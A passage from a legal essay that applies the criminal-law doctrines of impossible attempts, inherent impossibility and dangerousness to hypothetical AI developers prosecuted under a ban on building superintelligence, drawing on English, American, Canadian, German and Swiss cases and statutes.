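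The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated the charge. Michigan's old attempt statute does not mention the defendant's beliefs, but the majority did not think it needed to. The prosecution had to prove that Thousand intended to commit an offense and did some act toward committing it. Whether he could have completed the offense was "simply irrelevant". A would lose even more quickly under this test than under the Code, because the court would not have to imagine the facts as A believed them to be.

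Justice Marilyn Kelly disagreed. She argued that because Michigan's legislature had left out the Code's language about beliefs, the statute depended on whether the defendant "actually came close" to completing the crime. She was writing about legal impossibility, but her reasoning would also help A, because A never came close to building a superintelligence if current methods cannot produce one at any scale.

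### England changes its mind twice

After *Haughton v Smith*, a defendant in England was guilty of an attempt if he failed because his means were inadequate, as when a burglar's crowbar was too weak, but not if the crime was impossible by any means. In 1980 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed that impossibility should be no defense in either case, so courts would no longer need to tell the two apart. The commissioners accepted that their rule would in theory cover some odd cases, such as a person who buys goods so cheaply that he wrongly assumes they are stolen, but they thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to prosecute him.

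Parliament followed the next year with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. Under section 1(1), a person commits an attempt by doing an act that is "more than merely preparatory" with intent to commit the offense. Under section 1(2), a person may be guilty "even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible". Section 1(3) blocks the argument that someone like Jaffe intended only to buy a particular roll of cloth, which was legal. If his intention would have been criminal had the facts been as he believed, the court must treat it as criminal.

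The House of Lords soon heard a case much like the one the Law Commission had thought nobody would bring. Bernadette Ryan bought a video recorder for £110. She later reported a burglary at her home and told the police that the recorder had already been stolen when she bought it. Prosecutors could not prove that it was stolen, so they charged her with attempting to handle stolen goods. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) the Lords acquitted her by four to one. The majority considered buying a recorder that is not stolen "objectively innocent", and did not believe Parliament had meant to make it a crime merely because the buyer thought it was stolen.

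A year later the same court heard the appeal of Pyare Shivpuri, who had agreed to collect a suitcase and distribute the drugs inside for £1,000. When customs officers arrested him, he admitted that he believed he was handling heroin or cannabis. The substance was snuff or similar harmless vegetable matter. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986) the Lords upheld his conviction and overruled *Anderton v Ryan*. Lord Bridge, who had voted to acquit Ryan, wrote the main opinion. He now rejected the idea of an objectively innocent act, because every failed attempt is innocent in that sense. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket, for example, has taken nothing. Bridge concluded that the defendant's act has to be more than merely preparatory to the offense he *intended*, whether or not he could have committed it. Lord Hailsham, who had helped acquit Smith in 1973, agreed that Shivpuri was guilty.

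Developer A would therefore lose in England. Its leaders intend to develop a superintelligence, so section 1(3) is not needed to supply the intent. Starting the run is very likely more than merely preparatory, though that would be a question of fact. Section 1(2) rules out the defense that the run could not have succeeded, whether because the run was too small, the method fails at any scale, or no method works. In each case, the facts are such that the offense is impossible, which is the situation section 1(2) covers. A would probably have lost under *Anderton v Ryan* as well, because its leaders did not get the superintelligence they wanted, whereas Ryan did get the recorder she wanted.

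The Act would apply even if a British ban did not mention attempts. Section 1 covers offenses that can be tried by a jury in the Crown Court, which would include an offense with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If Parliament wrote a separate attempt offense into the ban, section 3 would apply the same rule on impossibility to it, unless the new law conflicted with that rule.

Parliament changed the law of conspiracy at the same time, which matters to a laboratory with many staff. In *DPP v Nock* (1978), the defendants had agreed to extract cocaine from a powder that contained none, and the House of Lords quashed their conspiracy convictions. The case closely resembles a training method that fails at any scale, because no amount of the powder would have yielded cocaine. Section 5 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* reversed the rule, so people who agree to commit a crime are now guilty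 of conspiracy even if facts unknown to them make the crime impossible.

Other countries reached similar results. In *United States v. Dynar* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of Dynar, who had tried to launder what he thought was drug money but was actually US government money used in an FBI sting. His lawyers argued, much as the *Jaffe* judges had, that nobody can know that money is dirty when it is clean. The court answered that knowledge is a true belief, and that only the belief, not its truth, is part of a person's state of mind. Dynar believed the money was dirty, so he had the state of mind required for an attempt. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Incitement, Conspiracy and Attempt* also recommended removing the defense, as part of reforms modeled on English changes that had worked well in practice.

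### Federal law without a definition of attempt

US federal law is less settled. It has no general attempt statute. Congress instead punishes attempts at particular crimes, as the second part of the model offense does. According to the Congressional Research Service, these statutes usually just forbid the attempt and set the penalty, leaving the courts to define an attempt. In 1971 a national commission proposed a federal code under which neither factual nor legal impossibility would be a defense if the crime could have been committed had the facts been as the defendant believed. The effort to enact it failed in the Senate in 1982.

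The federal decision most useful to A is *United States v. Oviedo* (1976). Oviedo sold an undercover agent a pound of what he said was heroin. A quick chemical test seemed to confirm it, and agents found more of the substance hidden in a television set at his home. A laboratory identified it as procaine, an anesthetic that was not a controlled drug. Oviedo testified that he had known this and was trying to cheat the buyer. The jury did not believe him and convicted him of attempting to distribute heroin.

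The Fifth Circuit, which had upheld Roy Mandujano's conviction two years earlier, reversed Oviedo's. The judges did not want the result to depend on whether they called the impossibility legal or factual. But they refused to let a jury convict on its view of Oviedo's state of mind, which they called "the subject of inference and speculation" in a footnote that the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quotes. They required the defendant's acts to mark his conduct as criminal without any reliance on his intent. Real heroin would have met that requirement. Without it, the acts were ambiguous, because a man cheating a drug buyer would also call the powder heroin and might also hide it.

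This could help A. Large training runs are legal under the model offense, and companies that don't want to build a superintelligence also do them. A prosecutor would point to A's statements to investors, but Oviedo's statement that he was selling heroin was not enough to uphold his conviction, and companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate to investors. Better evidence would be conduct that makes sense only if A was trying to build a superintelligence, such as preparing elaborate tests for superhuman ability in every domain.

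However, *Oviedo* protects A mainly because A's conduct looks ordinary, not because the run was doomed. A laboratory with a working method could make much the same argument until the run was finished. Other courts have also been less demanding. The Third Circuit upheld a conviction for selling a fake drug ingredient in *United States v. Everett* (1983), and in a 2001 case that Levy quotes, the Fifth Circuit itself wrote that it had "properly eschewed the semantical thicket of the impossibility defense". *Oviedo*'s language has not disappeared, though. In a 2005 decision quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Sixth Circuit still required "objective acts that mark the defendant's conduct as criminal in nature".

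The judges in *Everett* were worried about undercover work. They wrote in a footnote that if a fake ingredient gave the buyer or seller a defense, the government would have to "furnish real drugs or abandon hope of obtaining attempt convictions". Similarly, if a ban on superintelligence allowed the defense, an undercover agent who offered a laboratory a secret training recipe would need to supply one that worked.

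In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), prosecutors accused Kai-Lo Hsu and others of trying to buy the manufacturing process for Taxol, a cancer drug, from an undercover FBI agent. The defendants' lawyers demanded the complete documents from the sting to argue that they contained no real trade secrets and that the theft had therefore been legally impossible. The Third Circuit acknowledged that it was the only federal appeals court still recognizing legal impossibility as a common-law defense, a legacy of *Berrigan*. But it held that Congress could not have meant this "somewhat obscure and rarely used" defense to apply to attempts under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, because the government would then have to give trade secrets to the people it accused of trying to steal them. The prosecution had to prove only that the defendants believed they were stealing trade secrets.

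*Hsu* leaves a little room for the defense in the Third Circuit if a ban does not mention impossibility, but A could not easily use it, because A's problem is factual impossibility, which no federal court treats as a defense. The court's practical point matters more for A. If a developer were guilty only when its method could have worked, prosecutors would have to prove in court that it could have. They would need an expert who knew how to build a superintelligence, and the trial might teach others how to build one.

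## Inherent impossibility and means no sensible person would trust

Some of the codes that abolished the impossibility defense kept an exception for absurd methods, such as trying to kill someone with a curse. Lawyers call this inherent impossibility. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Bird* (1979), Chief Justice Sheran defined it as using means that a reasonable person would view as "completely inappropriate to the objectives sought". Developer C, who expected a typed prompt to turn a laptop chatbot into a superintelligence, needs this exception more than the other developers do.

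### Bad shots and popguns

Inherent impossibility is a form of factual impossibility, because the defendant is wrong about a fact rather than the law. Preis (1999), in *Edges of Exculpation*, distinguishes it from ordinary factual impossibility by the size of the mistake. He compares an 1869 Indiana case, in which the defendant shot at someone from too far away for the bullet to kill, with a hypothetical a Kansas court discussed in 1983, in which someone tries to sink a battleship with a popgun. Both weapons were too weak, but the Indiana defendant had misjudged a distance, while anyone could have seen that the popgun could not work. The Indiana court allowed no impossibility defense, but the Kansas court thought the popgun attack would not deserve a conviction.

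The attempts also usually fail for different reasons. A killer with an unloaded gun has a sound method and gets one detail wrong, but a popgun will not sink a battleship however carefully the attacker loads and aims it.

Preis concludes that the exception applies only if the defendant's belief in the method was extremely unreasonable as well as wrong. In *State v. Glover*, an 1888 South Carolina case that Preis describes, a girl gave a drug to a seventeen-month-old child after hearing that a single drop would be fatal. The court upheld the finding of guilt and called it "wholly immaterial" whether the drug was poisonous. If the drug was harmless, a bigger dose would not have killed the child either, but the girl had some reason to think the drug was deadly.

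One reason to excuse people who use hopeless means is that their intent may be hard to prove. Preis argues that someone who really wanted to sink a battleship would bring more than a popgun, so choosing a popgun casts doubt on the intent. This argument works well when a defendant might have been joking or play-acting. It helps C much less, because C sincerely wanted a superintelligence and may have left a diary full of plans.

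Another reason comes from the objectivist view that courts should judge an attempt partly by what the conduct showed or risked. Dressler points out in *Defense* that firing a popgun at a battleship looks like playing around and alarms nobody. Enker's *Impossibility in Criminal Attempts* (1969) discusses a man who stirs sugar into someone's tea believing it is poison. Observers would see only a man putting sugar in tea, so a conviction depends entirely on what the jury thinks was in his mind. C's conduct is just as ordinary, since huge numbers of people type prompts into chatbots.

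On the subjectivist view, C is as blameworthy as the large laboratory, Developer A. Another worry, in the words of a critic Preis quotes, is that the "voodoo witch-doctor may use a gun next time". Preis answers that being dangerous is not a crime. If someone is badly out of touch with reality, the state may have grounds to confine that person for treatment, but he thinks this is different from punishing an attempt.

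### Curses, red mercury and an X-ray machine

Courts rarely get the chance to apply the exception. In 1989 two brothers named Ivy were accused in Mississippi of plotting to kill a judge by voodoo, but an accusation sets no precedent. Most of what judges have written about magic is dicta, remarks they did not need to make to decide the case. In 1863 an English court remarked that trying to kill by witchcraft would not be attempted murder, because laws exist to prevent "crime and mischief" and not to punish sin. A Pennsylvania court in 1933 placed hexing among the "trifles" that do not concern the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1897 that doing what you expect to cause the crime is usually an attempt "unless the expectation is very absurd".

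Dressler thinks the curse is a poor example anyway, because a victim who believes in voodoo could die of fright.

Preis does cite one defendant who seems to have benefited, in *Dahlberg v. People* (1907). An Illinois court held that throwing red pepper into a person's eyes was an inherently impossible way to blind them. Pepper in the eyes is much more alarming than a popgun, and another court could plausibly have decided the case differently.

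Belief in a substance that may not exist is a harder case than belief in magic. In July 2006 a jury at the Old Bailey in London cleared Roque Fernandes, Dominic Martins and Abdurahman Kanyare of plotting to supply terrorists with "red mercury". Mazher Mahmood, an undercover reporter for the *News of the World*, had caught them in a sting. The Independent described red mercury as a rare radioactive material that could be used in a bomb. The Register's *Amazing terror weapons* (2006) called it imaginary and the trial ludicrous. If The Register was right, nobody could have carried out the plot.

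The acquittals probably did not rest on the impossibility defense. None of the charges was attempt. According to the Birmingham Post, two of the three charges were for conspiring to arrange money or property for terrorists, and the third was for possessing a dangerous mercury-based substance for terrorist use. By 2006, impossibility had long ceased to be a defense to conspiracy in English law. The jury may have doubted that the men intended to help terrorists, or distrusted the sting. The case went to trial even though the existence of red mercury was doubtful. LCCSA's *Three cleared of plotting dirty bomb* (2006), a press report on the website of a London lawyers' association, said the trial lasted three months and cost close to £1 million. The three men had spent almost two years in jail by the time they were acquitted.

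Glendon Scott Crawford was an industrial mechanic from upstate New York and a self-professed member of the Ku Klux Klan. He planned to turn a commercially available X-ray machine into a weapon, hide it in a van or truck outside a mosque, and switch it on by remote control. People going in and out would receive lethal doses of radiation without noticing. Undercover FBI agents supplied the machine after altering it so that it could not hurt anyone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Upstate New York Man Convicted for his Role in Attempting to Develop* (2015). A jury convicted him in August 2015 of attempting to produce and use a radiological dispersal device, among other charges. He received 30 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims*.

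The agents' alterations make this ordinary factual impossibility, like the unloaded gun. Even if the design was also flawed, and a working machine could not have delivered a lethal dose from a parked van, Crawford's case would still be very different from the popgun case. Large doses of X-rays do kill people, the equipment was real, and it would take a physicist to say whether the plan was sound. A developer who uses real computers and a method that does produce capable models is in much the same position as Crawford.

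### Five surviving rules

The rules that make an exception for absurd means, or come close to doing so, differ a lot in their wording:

- In Minnesota, an act is not an attempt if its impossibility "would have been clearly evident to a person of normal understanding". This is the language of the Minnesota Legislature's *609.17 Attempts*.
- New Jersey altered two of the three limbs it took from the Model Penal Code. Where the Code refers to circumstances as the defendant believes them to be, the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2C:5-1* (2024) refers to circumstances "as a reasonable person would believe them to be". The limb on causing a result, such as a death, has no such wording and requires only the purpose of causing the result.
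- Section 5.05(2) of the Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce the penalty or dismiss the charge. The conduct must be so unlikely to lead to a crime that "neither such conduct nor the actor presents a public danger".
- Under section 23(3) of the German Criminal Code, a court may waive or reduce the punishment if the offender, out of "gross ignorance", did not realize that the attempt could never have succeeded. The attempt must have been hopeless because of the means or because of the thing it was aimed at.
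- Article 22(2) of the Swiss code has nearly the same test, with "a serious lack of judgement" in place of gross ignorance, but the court then imposes no penalty at all. The text is in the Swiss Criminal Code's *Criminal liability for attempts* (1937).

The German and Swiss rules are closer than they appear in English translation, because both originals use the phrase *grober Unverstand*, which roughly means a gross failure of understanding.

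Minnesota's test depends on how the plan would have looked to an ordinary observer, and the German and Swiss tests depend on why the offender failed to see that it could not work. Under section 5.05(2), a judge instead has to decide how likely the conduct was to lead to a crime and how dangerous the defendant is, regardless of what anyone could have seen. That decision might require expert evidence even if the defendant's belief was understandable.

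A defendant who satisfies Minnesota's test is not guilty, while a German court can find someone guilty and then decline to punish. Dressler counts only one American state with a statutory defense of inherent impossibility. Preis lists more, including Colorado, Pennsylvania and North Dakota, but he also counts states where using absurd means can only reduce the sentence. He notes that Alabama, Georgia and Hawaii declined to adopt section 5.05(2).

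None of these provisions would apply automatically to a federal ban on superintelligence. Congress could include one in the ban, or a defendant could ask the court to recognize the exception without a statute. Preis cites a 1979 decision in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recognized inherent impossibility as a defense but found that the facts did not support it.

### Developer C's prompt

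C's case looks easy, because nobody who understood the chatbot would have expected the prompt to work.

Minnesota's test, however, refers to a person of normal understanding. Everyone knows that a popgun cannot sink a battleship, but many people do not know how a chatbot works, and a juror might well believe that the right words could unlock its hidden abilities. C's defense is therefore less secure than it would be for someone who used a curse. C should probably still win, because an ordinary person would suspect that if typing a paragraph into a laptop could produce a superintelligence, somebody would have done it already.

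The defense would be weaker still if C gave the same prompt to a system that could write its own training software and rent a data center to run it. An expert would immediately see that this is a different kind of plan, but someone with no technical knowledge might find the two plans equally plausible or equally silly.

In New Jersey, C is worse off for having finished. The reasonable-person wording applies to someone partway through a plan, but C has entered the prompt and has nothing left to do. Prosecutors could therefore use the limb on causing a result, which requires only that C acted with the purpose of producing a superintelligence. (This assumes that the existence of a superintelligence counts as a result, which seems likely for a crime of developing one.) C would very likely have gone free if the police had arrived just before C pressed Enter, because a jury would then have had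 to consider what a reasonable person would believe about the prompt. As it is, C may be guilty, and would have to rely on a separate New Jersey provision that Preis lists among the laws on inherent impossibility.

Under the Model Penal Code, C is guilty of an attempt but is a natural candidate for section 5.05(2). Preis quotes Herbert Wechsler, who led the drafting of the Code, telling the American Law Institute in 1960 that the provision would let courts dismiss cases against "hex murderers and so on". C's conduct was harmless, but whether C is dangerous depends on what C would do next. The drafters warned in their commentary that many people who fail with inadequate methods will realize the methods are futile and look for better ones. An amateur with a laptop has few better methods available, but a judge might be less forgiving if C worked as an engineer at an AI company and could use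 its data center.

A Swiss court that found a serious lack of judgement would have to leave C unpunished, and a German court could choose to. German writers debate whether attempts based on superstition belong under section 23(3) or in a category of their own. C's belief may not count as superstition, since it concerns a real machine and a real method of giving it instructions.

Yeager would approach C differently, by distinguishing mistakes from delusions. More information can correct a mistake but not a delusion. If C accepts a clear explanation of why prompts do not alter the network, C was mistaken, but if C still insists that the prompt will work tomorrow, C is probably deluded. Yeager thinks people whose plans rest on delusion or fantasy are too disconnected from reality for the law to treat them as having attempted a crime, though they may need help.

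This distinction is an imperfect guide to danger, because a C who accepts the explanation might then find a method that works, while one who refuses to learn will keep typing harmless prompts.

### Developer A and the gap between absurd and reasonable

Developer A, whose leaders expected to reach superintelligence by scaling current methods, would lose on this defense in Minnesota, because the project's impossibility would not be clearly evident to a person of normal understanding who toured the data center.

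The German and Swiss rules apply only to an attempt that could not have succeeded under any circumstances. If A's run failed only because it was too small, a bigger one would have worked, so the rules probably do not apply. If current methods fail at any scale, A meets this requirement but must still show gross ignorance, which is difficult for a company full of specialists.

Section 5.05(2) is not much better for A. A method that fails at every scale is unlikely to result in the crime, but the judge must also find that A itself is no danger to the public. A has a lot of money, a skilled staff, several data centers and a declared wish to build a superintelligence, so it could switch to another method next year.

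New Jersey may be the best place for A, at least while the run is still going. Its test differs from Minnesota's, though the two can sound alike. A plan can be too plausible to be obviously impossible and still be one that a reasonable person would not expect to work.

Suppose a reasonable person who had studied the evidence would give A's method one chance in five of reaching superintelligence. In Minnesota, A is guilty, since a method with those odds does not look clearly impossible. In New Jersey, prosecutors would have to show that A had taken a substantial step under the circumstances as a reasonable person would believe them to be, and that person would believe the run would probably fail. Read literally, the New Jersey statute would not make A guilty until its staff took the last step they thought necessary, when the provision on results would apply.

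New Jersey judges might not accept that reading. A footnote in the state's model jury charge on attempt says that the first limb of the statute "rejects outright the defense of impossibility". The model charge on attempted murder tells jurors that circumstances unknown to the defendant that prevented success are not a defense. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the reasonable-person wording. A court could also decide that the wording is satisfied if a reasonable person might have shared A's belief, and A would then probably lose.

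### When the experts disagree

The closest precedents for A are HIV cases from when doctors were unsure whether a bite or saliva could transmit the virus. In June 1989 Gregory Smith, a New Jersey jail inmate with HIV, bit a corrections officer after threatening to give him AIDS. At trial, an infectious disease specialist testified for the prosecution that a bite could transmit the virus on rare occasions. A defense specialist called the chance "extremely remote". Smith testified that he believed it was impossible. The jury did not believe him and convicted him of attempted murder, for which he received 20 years.

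In *State v. Smith* (1993), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the conviction, writing that it "cannot and need not decide if a bite can transmit HIV". The trial judge had sent the case to the jury under the provision on causing a result, so only Smith's purpose and belief mattered. His lawyers also compared the bite to a voodoo incantation. The judges replied that believing a bite could transmit HIV was not necessarily absurd in the way that believing in a curse is, and noted that even the defense's expert had conceded a remote possibility.

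The same opinion reviews similar cases from other states, including one from Georgia in which an expert described transmission through saliva as only a "theoretical possibility". The Georgia appeals court answered that a theoretical possibility is still a possibility. It also treated the unsettled science as evidence that the defendant could have believed the bite would infect his victim.

A Texas jury convicted Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, of attempted murder for spitting on a guard. Texas law required an act that "could have caused" the guard's death, so the jury had to weigh the medical evidence. On appeal, Weeks asked the court to accept as an established fact that spitting cannot spread HIV. The judges acknowledged that many experts thought so, but refused because the matter was still open to reasonable dispute. Doctors now agree that spitting does not transmit the virus, which means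 Weeks was convicted of an attempt that could not have worked.

Uncertainty helps the prosecution when a defendant claims that the method was absurd, although it usually helps the defendant because the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A's lawyers might find ten researchers to testify that scaling cannot produce a superintelligence. If one credible researcher disagrees, it becomes very hard to argue that the impossibility was clear to a person of normal understanding. Even without a dissenter, a defense that needs several days of technical testimony suggests that the impossibility was not obvious.

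### The ordinary person and the expert

Ordinary people and experts would sometimes give different answers. Preis borrows an example in which a would-be killer reads in a renowned medical journal that aspirin mixed with coffee is lethal, and tries it. Many people have taken aspirin with coffee, so a person of normal understanding would know that it does not kill. Preis objects that Minnesota's wording would therefore acquit someone whose belief was reasonable and whose intent was real. He would convict, because he thinks the exception should depend on the defendant's reasons for the belief. On that approach, C could also be convicted if a respected journal had published the prompt with a convincing account of why it would work.

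The opposite problem seems more likely with AI. An engineer might train a tiny network on ten old computers for a year, expecting a superintelligence to emerge. Every researcher in the field would know the plan was hopeless, but a juror who saw the running machines and the graphs of falling error might not. Read literally, Minnesota's statute would give the engineer no defense, because the impossibility was evident only to specialists.

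The German and Swiss rules concern the offender's own failure to understand, so a court could take the engineer's training into account. The training might help the engineer, because the failure is worse in someone who should have known better. It would be odd if the law excused the engineer but punished an untrained amateur who made the same mistake. A rule based on common knowledge would avoid that result but give little protection to anyone whose mistake was technical.

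A's investors could also be evidence that a sensible person could share A's belief. They are presumably sensible people, many of them took expert advice, and they risked large sums on the method. But many may have been investing in coding assistants and other ordinary products, with superintelligence as a distant possibility. Willingness to pay is also weak evidence that something exists. The Register described red mercury as a scam, and scams depend on people who will pay. If C had raised $50 million to type longer prompts into the same laptop chatbot, the plan would be just as hopeless.

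### Can a contested scientific bet be gross ignorance?

A prosecutor might argue from the HIV cases that betting on a contested scientific question is never gross ignorance. This is nearly right, but "contested" needs a fairly specific meaning.

The experts must disagree about the claim the defendant relied on. C's lawyers could truthfully tell a court that researchers disagree about whether chatbot technology will lead to superintelligence, but none of those researchers thinks that C's prompt would produce it on C's laptop. In Smith's case, by contrast, the specialists disagreed about the very thing he had done.

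The disagreement also has to be among people who understand the subject. A court would not treat perpetual motion as an open question just because it still has defenders. A laboratory that bets on scaling while researchers are divided has a weaker claim to this defense than one that carries on for years after experiments have settled the dispute against scaling. The first laboratory's belief is easier to call sensible.

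A leader of A might believe in scaling for a ridiculous reason, such as a horoscope. This case is more awkward because the leader's reasoning is grossly ignorant, but many well-informed people share the conclusion. Minnesota's test would not excuse the leader, since the impossibility was no more evident than before. The German and Swiss rules probably would not either, because they require that gross ignorance caused the offender to miss the impossibility, and well-informed people had missed it too.

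So a defendant who takes one side of a live dispute among informed people is not grossly ignorant, even if that side turns out to be wrong. While researchers remain divided about scaling, the evidence a court is likely to hear would therefore not qualify A for the exception. A might not want to argue for it anyway, because its lawyers would have to persuade the court that no sensible person could have believed what its leaders told investors, and those investors could then quote the argument in their own lawsuit.

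## Whether an attempt must carry real danger

Developer A, the large laboratory that expected to reach superintelligence by scaling current methods, could also argue that if its training run could never have produced a superintelligence, it put nobody in danger and should not be punished. This argument does not require A to call its own leaders foolish. It would fail in England and most of the United States, where courts would judge A on the facts as its leaders believed them to be. But several other countries accept a version of it, and a minority of English-speaking scholars think their own courts should too.

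The argument assumes that the state should punish only conduct that causes harm or danger, and that an attempt that could not succeed causes neither. People who accept something like this are called objectivists. Michael Cohen, a legal scholar whom Hasnas quotes, wrote that objectivists "would punish only dangerous acts", while subjectivists "would punish dangerous actors".

### Whether punishment requires harm or danger

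In *When Is an Attempt to Commit an Impossible Crime a Criminal Act?*, Spjut defends a version of the first premise. Every criminal offense restricts what people may do, and the restriction usually makes other people more secure. A ban on theft, for example, limits everyone's freedom a little and protects everyone's property. Spjut assumes that a restriction that benefits nobody has no moral justification. A ban on attempts must therefore also protect people, and it does so by forbidding acts that risk the harm.

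The drafters of the Model Penal Code agreed that criminal law should protect the public, but they worried more about the person than the act. In their commentary, which Hasnas quotes, they wrote that someone who attempts a crime is probably disposed to do such things "not alone on this occasion but on others". On this view, a harmless act can justify punishment because of what it reveals about the person.

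Weigend (1978), in *Why Lady Eldon Should Be Acquitted*, finds both the objectivist and subjectivist positions unsatisfactory. He quotes the medieval English jurist Bracton, who asked what harm an attempt did, "since the injury took no effect". If punishment required harm, a gunman who missed would go free. Objectivists avoid this result by treating danger as if it were harm, which Weigend calls a fiction. Subjectivists rely on knowing who is dangerous, but by the 1970s, he writes, research had shown that predictions of dangerousness greatly overestimated how many people would offend again.

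Hasnas, who does not support the Code, thinks its drafters could answer that they do not need predictions, because the Code punishes people for something they have already done that showed they were willing to break the law. This is a good answer, but it changes the reason for punishment from future danger to blame. A would then be guilty because its leaders chose to commit the crime, whether or not they would ever try again.

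The prosecution has a better reply to the first premise, based on deterrence, which fits superintelligence unusually well. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whom Hasnas also quotes, pointed out that some people may think that "if they succeed in committing some crime they will escape", but that they may be caught if they fail. Only a penalty for failure will deter them. A developer might easily reason this way, since a company that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to punish. If the sponsor of the UK bill is right that nobody would control it, a prison sentence after the project succeeded would no longer matter. The penalty for failure has to apply even to projects that cannot work, because a developer deciding whether to start does not know whether its project can work.

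### Danger in hindsight and danger at the time

The second premise is that an attempt that could not succeed causes no danger. Whether this is true depends on how much the person judging the danger is assumed to know.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), argue that risk always depends on someone's information. An observer who knew everything would know whether a shot would hit, and so would never call it risky. If a court uses all the facts, every failed attempt was both impossible and harmless. Weigend reaches a similar conclusion from decided cases. American courts have convicted people of attempts for cracking an empty safe, which endangers no one's money, and for firing into an empty bed, which endangers no one's life.

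Few objectivists want to abolish the crime of attempt, so they need a standard that ignores some of the facts. They usually ask how dangerous the act would have looked to a reasonable person at the time. Weigend complains that supporters of the danger theory have not settled whether to use this standard or the evidence available at trial.

The choice could decide A's case. Suppose well-informed researchers, on the day the run started, would have given it a one-in-fifty chance of producing a superintelligence. By that standard the run was dangerous, even though it was bound to fail. Firing a rifle through the wall of a house is dangerous in the same sense, even if the family turns out to be away. A one-in-fifty chance is also a large risk if the consequences would be as bad as supporters of a ban expect.

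To win under this standard, A would have to show that informed people could have ruled out success before the run began. Neither later scientific evidence nor the run's failure would help.

### The danger of one run and of runs like it

A court could also ask whether the type of conduct A engaged in is generally dangerous. A drunk driver who gets home along an empty road has not endangered anyone, but drunk driving is dangerous in general, and that is a good enough reason to punish it.

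Judging the danger is difficult because it can depend on how broadly we describe what A did. If A's run failed only because it was too small, then scaling current methods is dangerous, and A was doing that. If current methods cannot produce superintelligence at any scale, scaling them is harmless in this respect. But A was also trying to build a superintelligence, and other people who try may use methods that work. That broader activity is harmless only if no method works. A's lawyers would describe the activity narrowly and the prosecutors broadly, much as the lawyers in the stolen cloth cases disagreed about what the buyer was trying to buy.

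Enker distinguishes the risk that an act will cause harm from the risk that the same person will do something harmful later. In an ordinary attempt, the police have to stop the defendant before the crime is complete, so attempt is the only possible charge. But when the defendant is buying goods that are no longer stolen, the police can let him finish, because the purchase does no harm. Enker thinks punishing someone who has neither caused nor risked harm raises "a difficult moral issue".

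His point works well for Jaffe, because the police had already recovered the cloth and knew the sale was harmless. It works less well for A, because officers who arrive halfway through a training run don't know whether it is harmless and could not responsibly wait to find out.

### Protecting people whose conduct looks the same

Harmlessness is therefore a weak argument for A unless the impossibility was knowable in advance. Some objectivists argue instead from the mistakes that courts and prosecutors make.

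According to Enker, the physical elements of a crime protect innocent people. A defendant's beliefs are hard to prove and just as hard to disprove, and juries may believe a dubious informer because they dislike the defendant. When the crime is receiving stolen goods, requiring that the goods really were stolen reduces this risk, since people who never handle stolen goods are safe whatever anyone says about their thoughts. They lose that protection if the crime becomes buying *anything* in the belief that it is stolen.

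Enker would therefore acquit a man who stirs sugar into someone's tea believing it is poison, but convict one who uses too little real poison to kill. Putting poison in tea is strong evidence of a bad intention because hardly anyone does it innocently, and even a small dose might injure the victim. People often put sugar in tea innocently, and it would not poison anyone. For cases between these two, Enker would let judges reason by analogy, comparing what the defendant did with the completed crime.

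A's run falls somewhere between the sugar and the weak poison. Very few organizations can carry out such a run, but most of those that do want an ordinary product to sell. A's run is probably closer to the weak poison if it failed only because it was too small, because the same conduct on a larger scale would have been the crime itself. If current methods would fail at every scale, the comparison depends on how capable the method appeared.

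Enker also found a gap in the Model Penal Code. The drafters said that defendants in impossibility cases would be safe from conviction on weak evidence because their conduct has to corroborate their criminal purpose. But that requirement applies only to people who have not yet done everything they planned. It would protect A halfway through its run, but not after A started a final, automatic stage.

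Hasnas develops the worry about mistakes into a general theory. He concedes that people who attempt the impossible are often as blameworthy as other criminals. But he argues that deserving punishment is not enough to justify it, because fallible officials have to decide who deserves it. He imagines a prosecutor who wants a suspected drug courier to testify against the courier's boss. The courier flies into the country with talcum powder in his luggage, and the prosecutor threatens to charge him with attempting to smuggle heroin. A courier with a criminal record would have trouble persuading a jury that he knew it was talcum powder.

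Hasnas would therefore convict only if the defendant's conduct looked criminal to an observer who could not read the defendant's mind. He would acquit more defendants than courts did under the old common law, including the wife who used sugar instead of arsenic, although her mistake was factual.

Developer B, whose run looked identical but whose leaders expected it to fail, makes this argument more persuasive. If a jury can convict A because of what its leaders believed, then B's acquittal depends on the jury correctly judging what B's leaders believed. Subjectivists reply that guilt for many existing crimes already depends on the defendant's state of mind. Driving across a state line, for example, is innocent unless the driver does it to escape prosecution.

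Hasnas also has to weigh the harm of letting guilty people go, which he expects to be small because most people who fail at crimes would still be convicted. That is reasonable for cases involving stolen laptops or talcum powder, but less reassuring for superintelligence, where a single acquitted developer who later succeeds could do more damage than all the wrongful acquittals in an ordinary year.

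Hasnas's argument for protecting a laboratory whose method could not work applies equally to one whose method worked, because that laboratory would look just as innocent until the run was almost over.

### Alarm, motive and contact with reality

Weigend's own solution is to treat public alarm as the harm, so he would punish an impossible attempt if it would have alarmed an average observer. He points out that before English law had a general crime of attempt, it punished people for going armed, lying in wait and wandering about at night. These people had not injured anyone, but they had frightened the community.

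The observer in this test knows whatever could be seen from outside, such as the fact that a glass contains water, and hears anything the defendant says while acting. Earlier statements and later confessions do not count. Weigend would convict a man who put a harmless trace of cyanide in someone's whiskey, but not one who silently added water, believing it was poison. A man who shoots at a tree stump, mistaking it for his enemy, is guilty if he has just told his companions that he is about to kill his enemy.

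Nobody can see from outside a data center that a training method will fail. If A's leaders told the staff on launch day that this run would produce a superintelligence, an average person might well be alarmed, and Weigend would probably convict. He would not mind if the alarm was irrational, since he thinks defendants take that risk. But if the leaders said nothing that day and had made all their announcements to investors months before, A might be acquitted. It is hard to see why the timing of the announcements should matter so much.

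A further problem, which Weigend admits in a footnote, is that many attempts happen in secret and alarm nobody. He therefore has to count the danger of causing alarm as a harm. This is close to the fiction he criticized in other objectivists, though he argues that his version is more limited.

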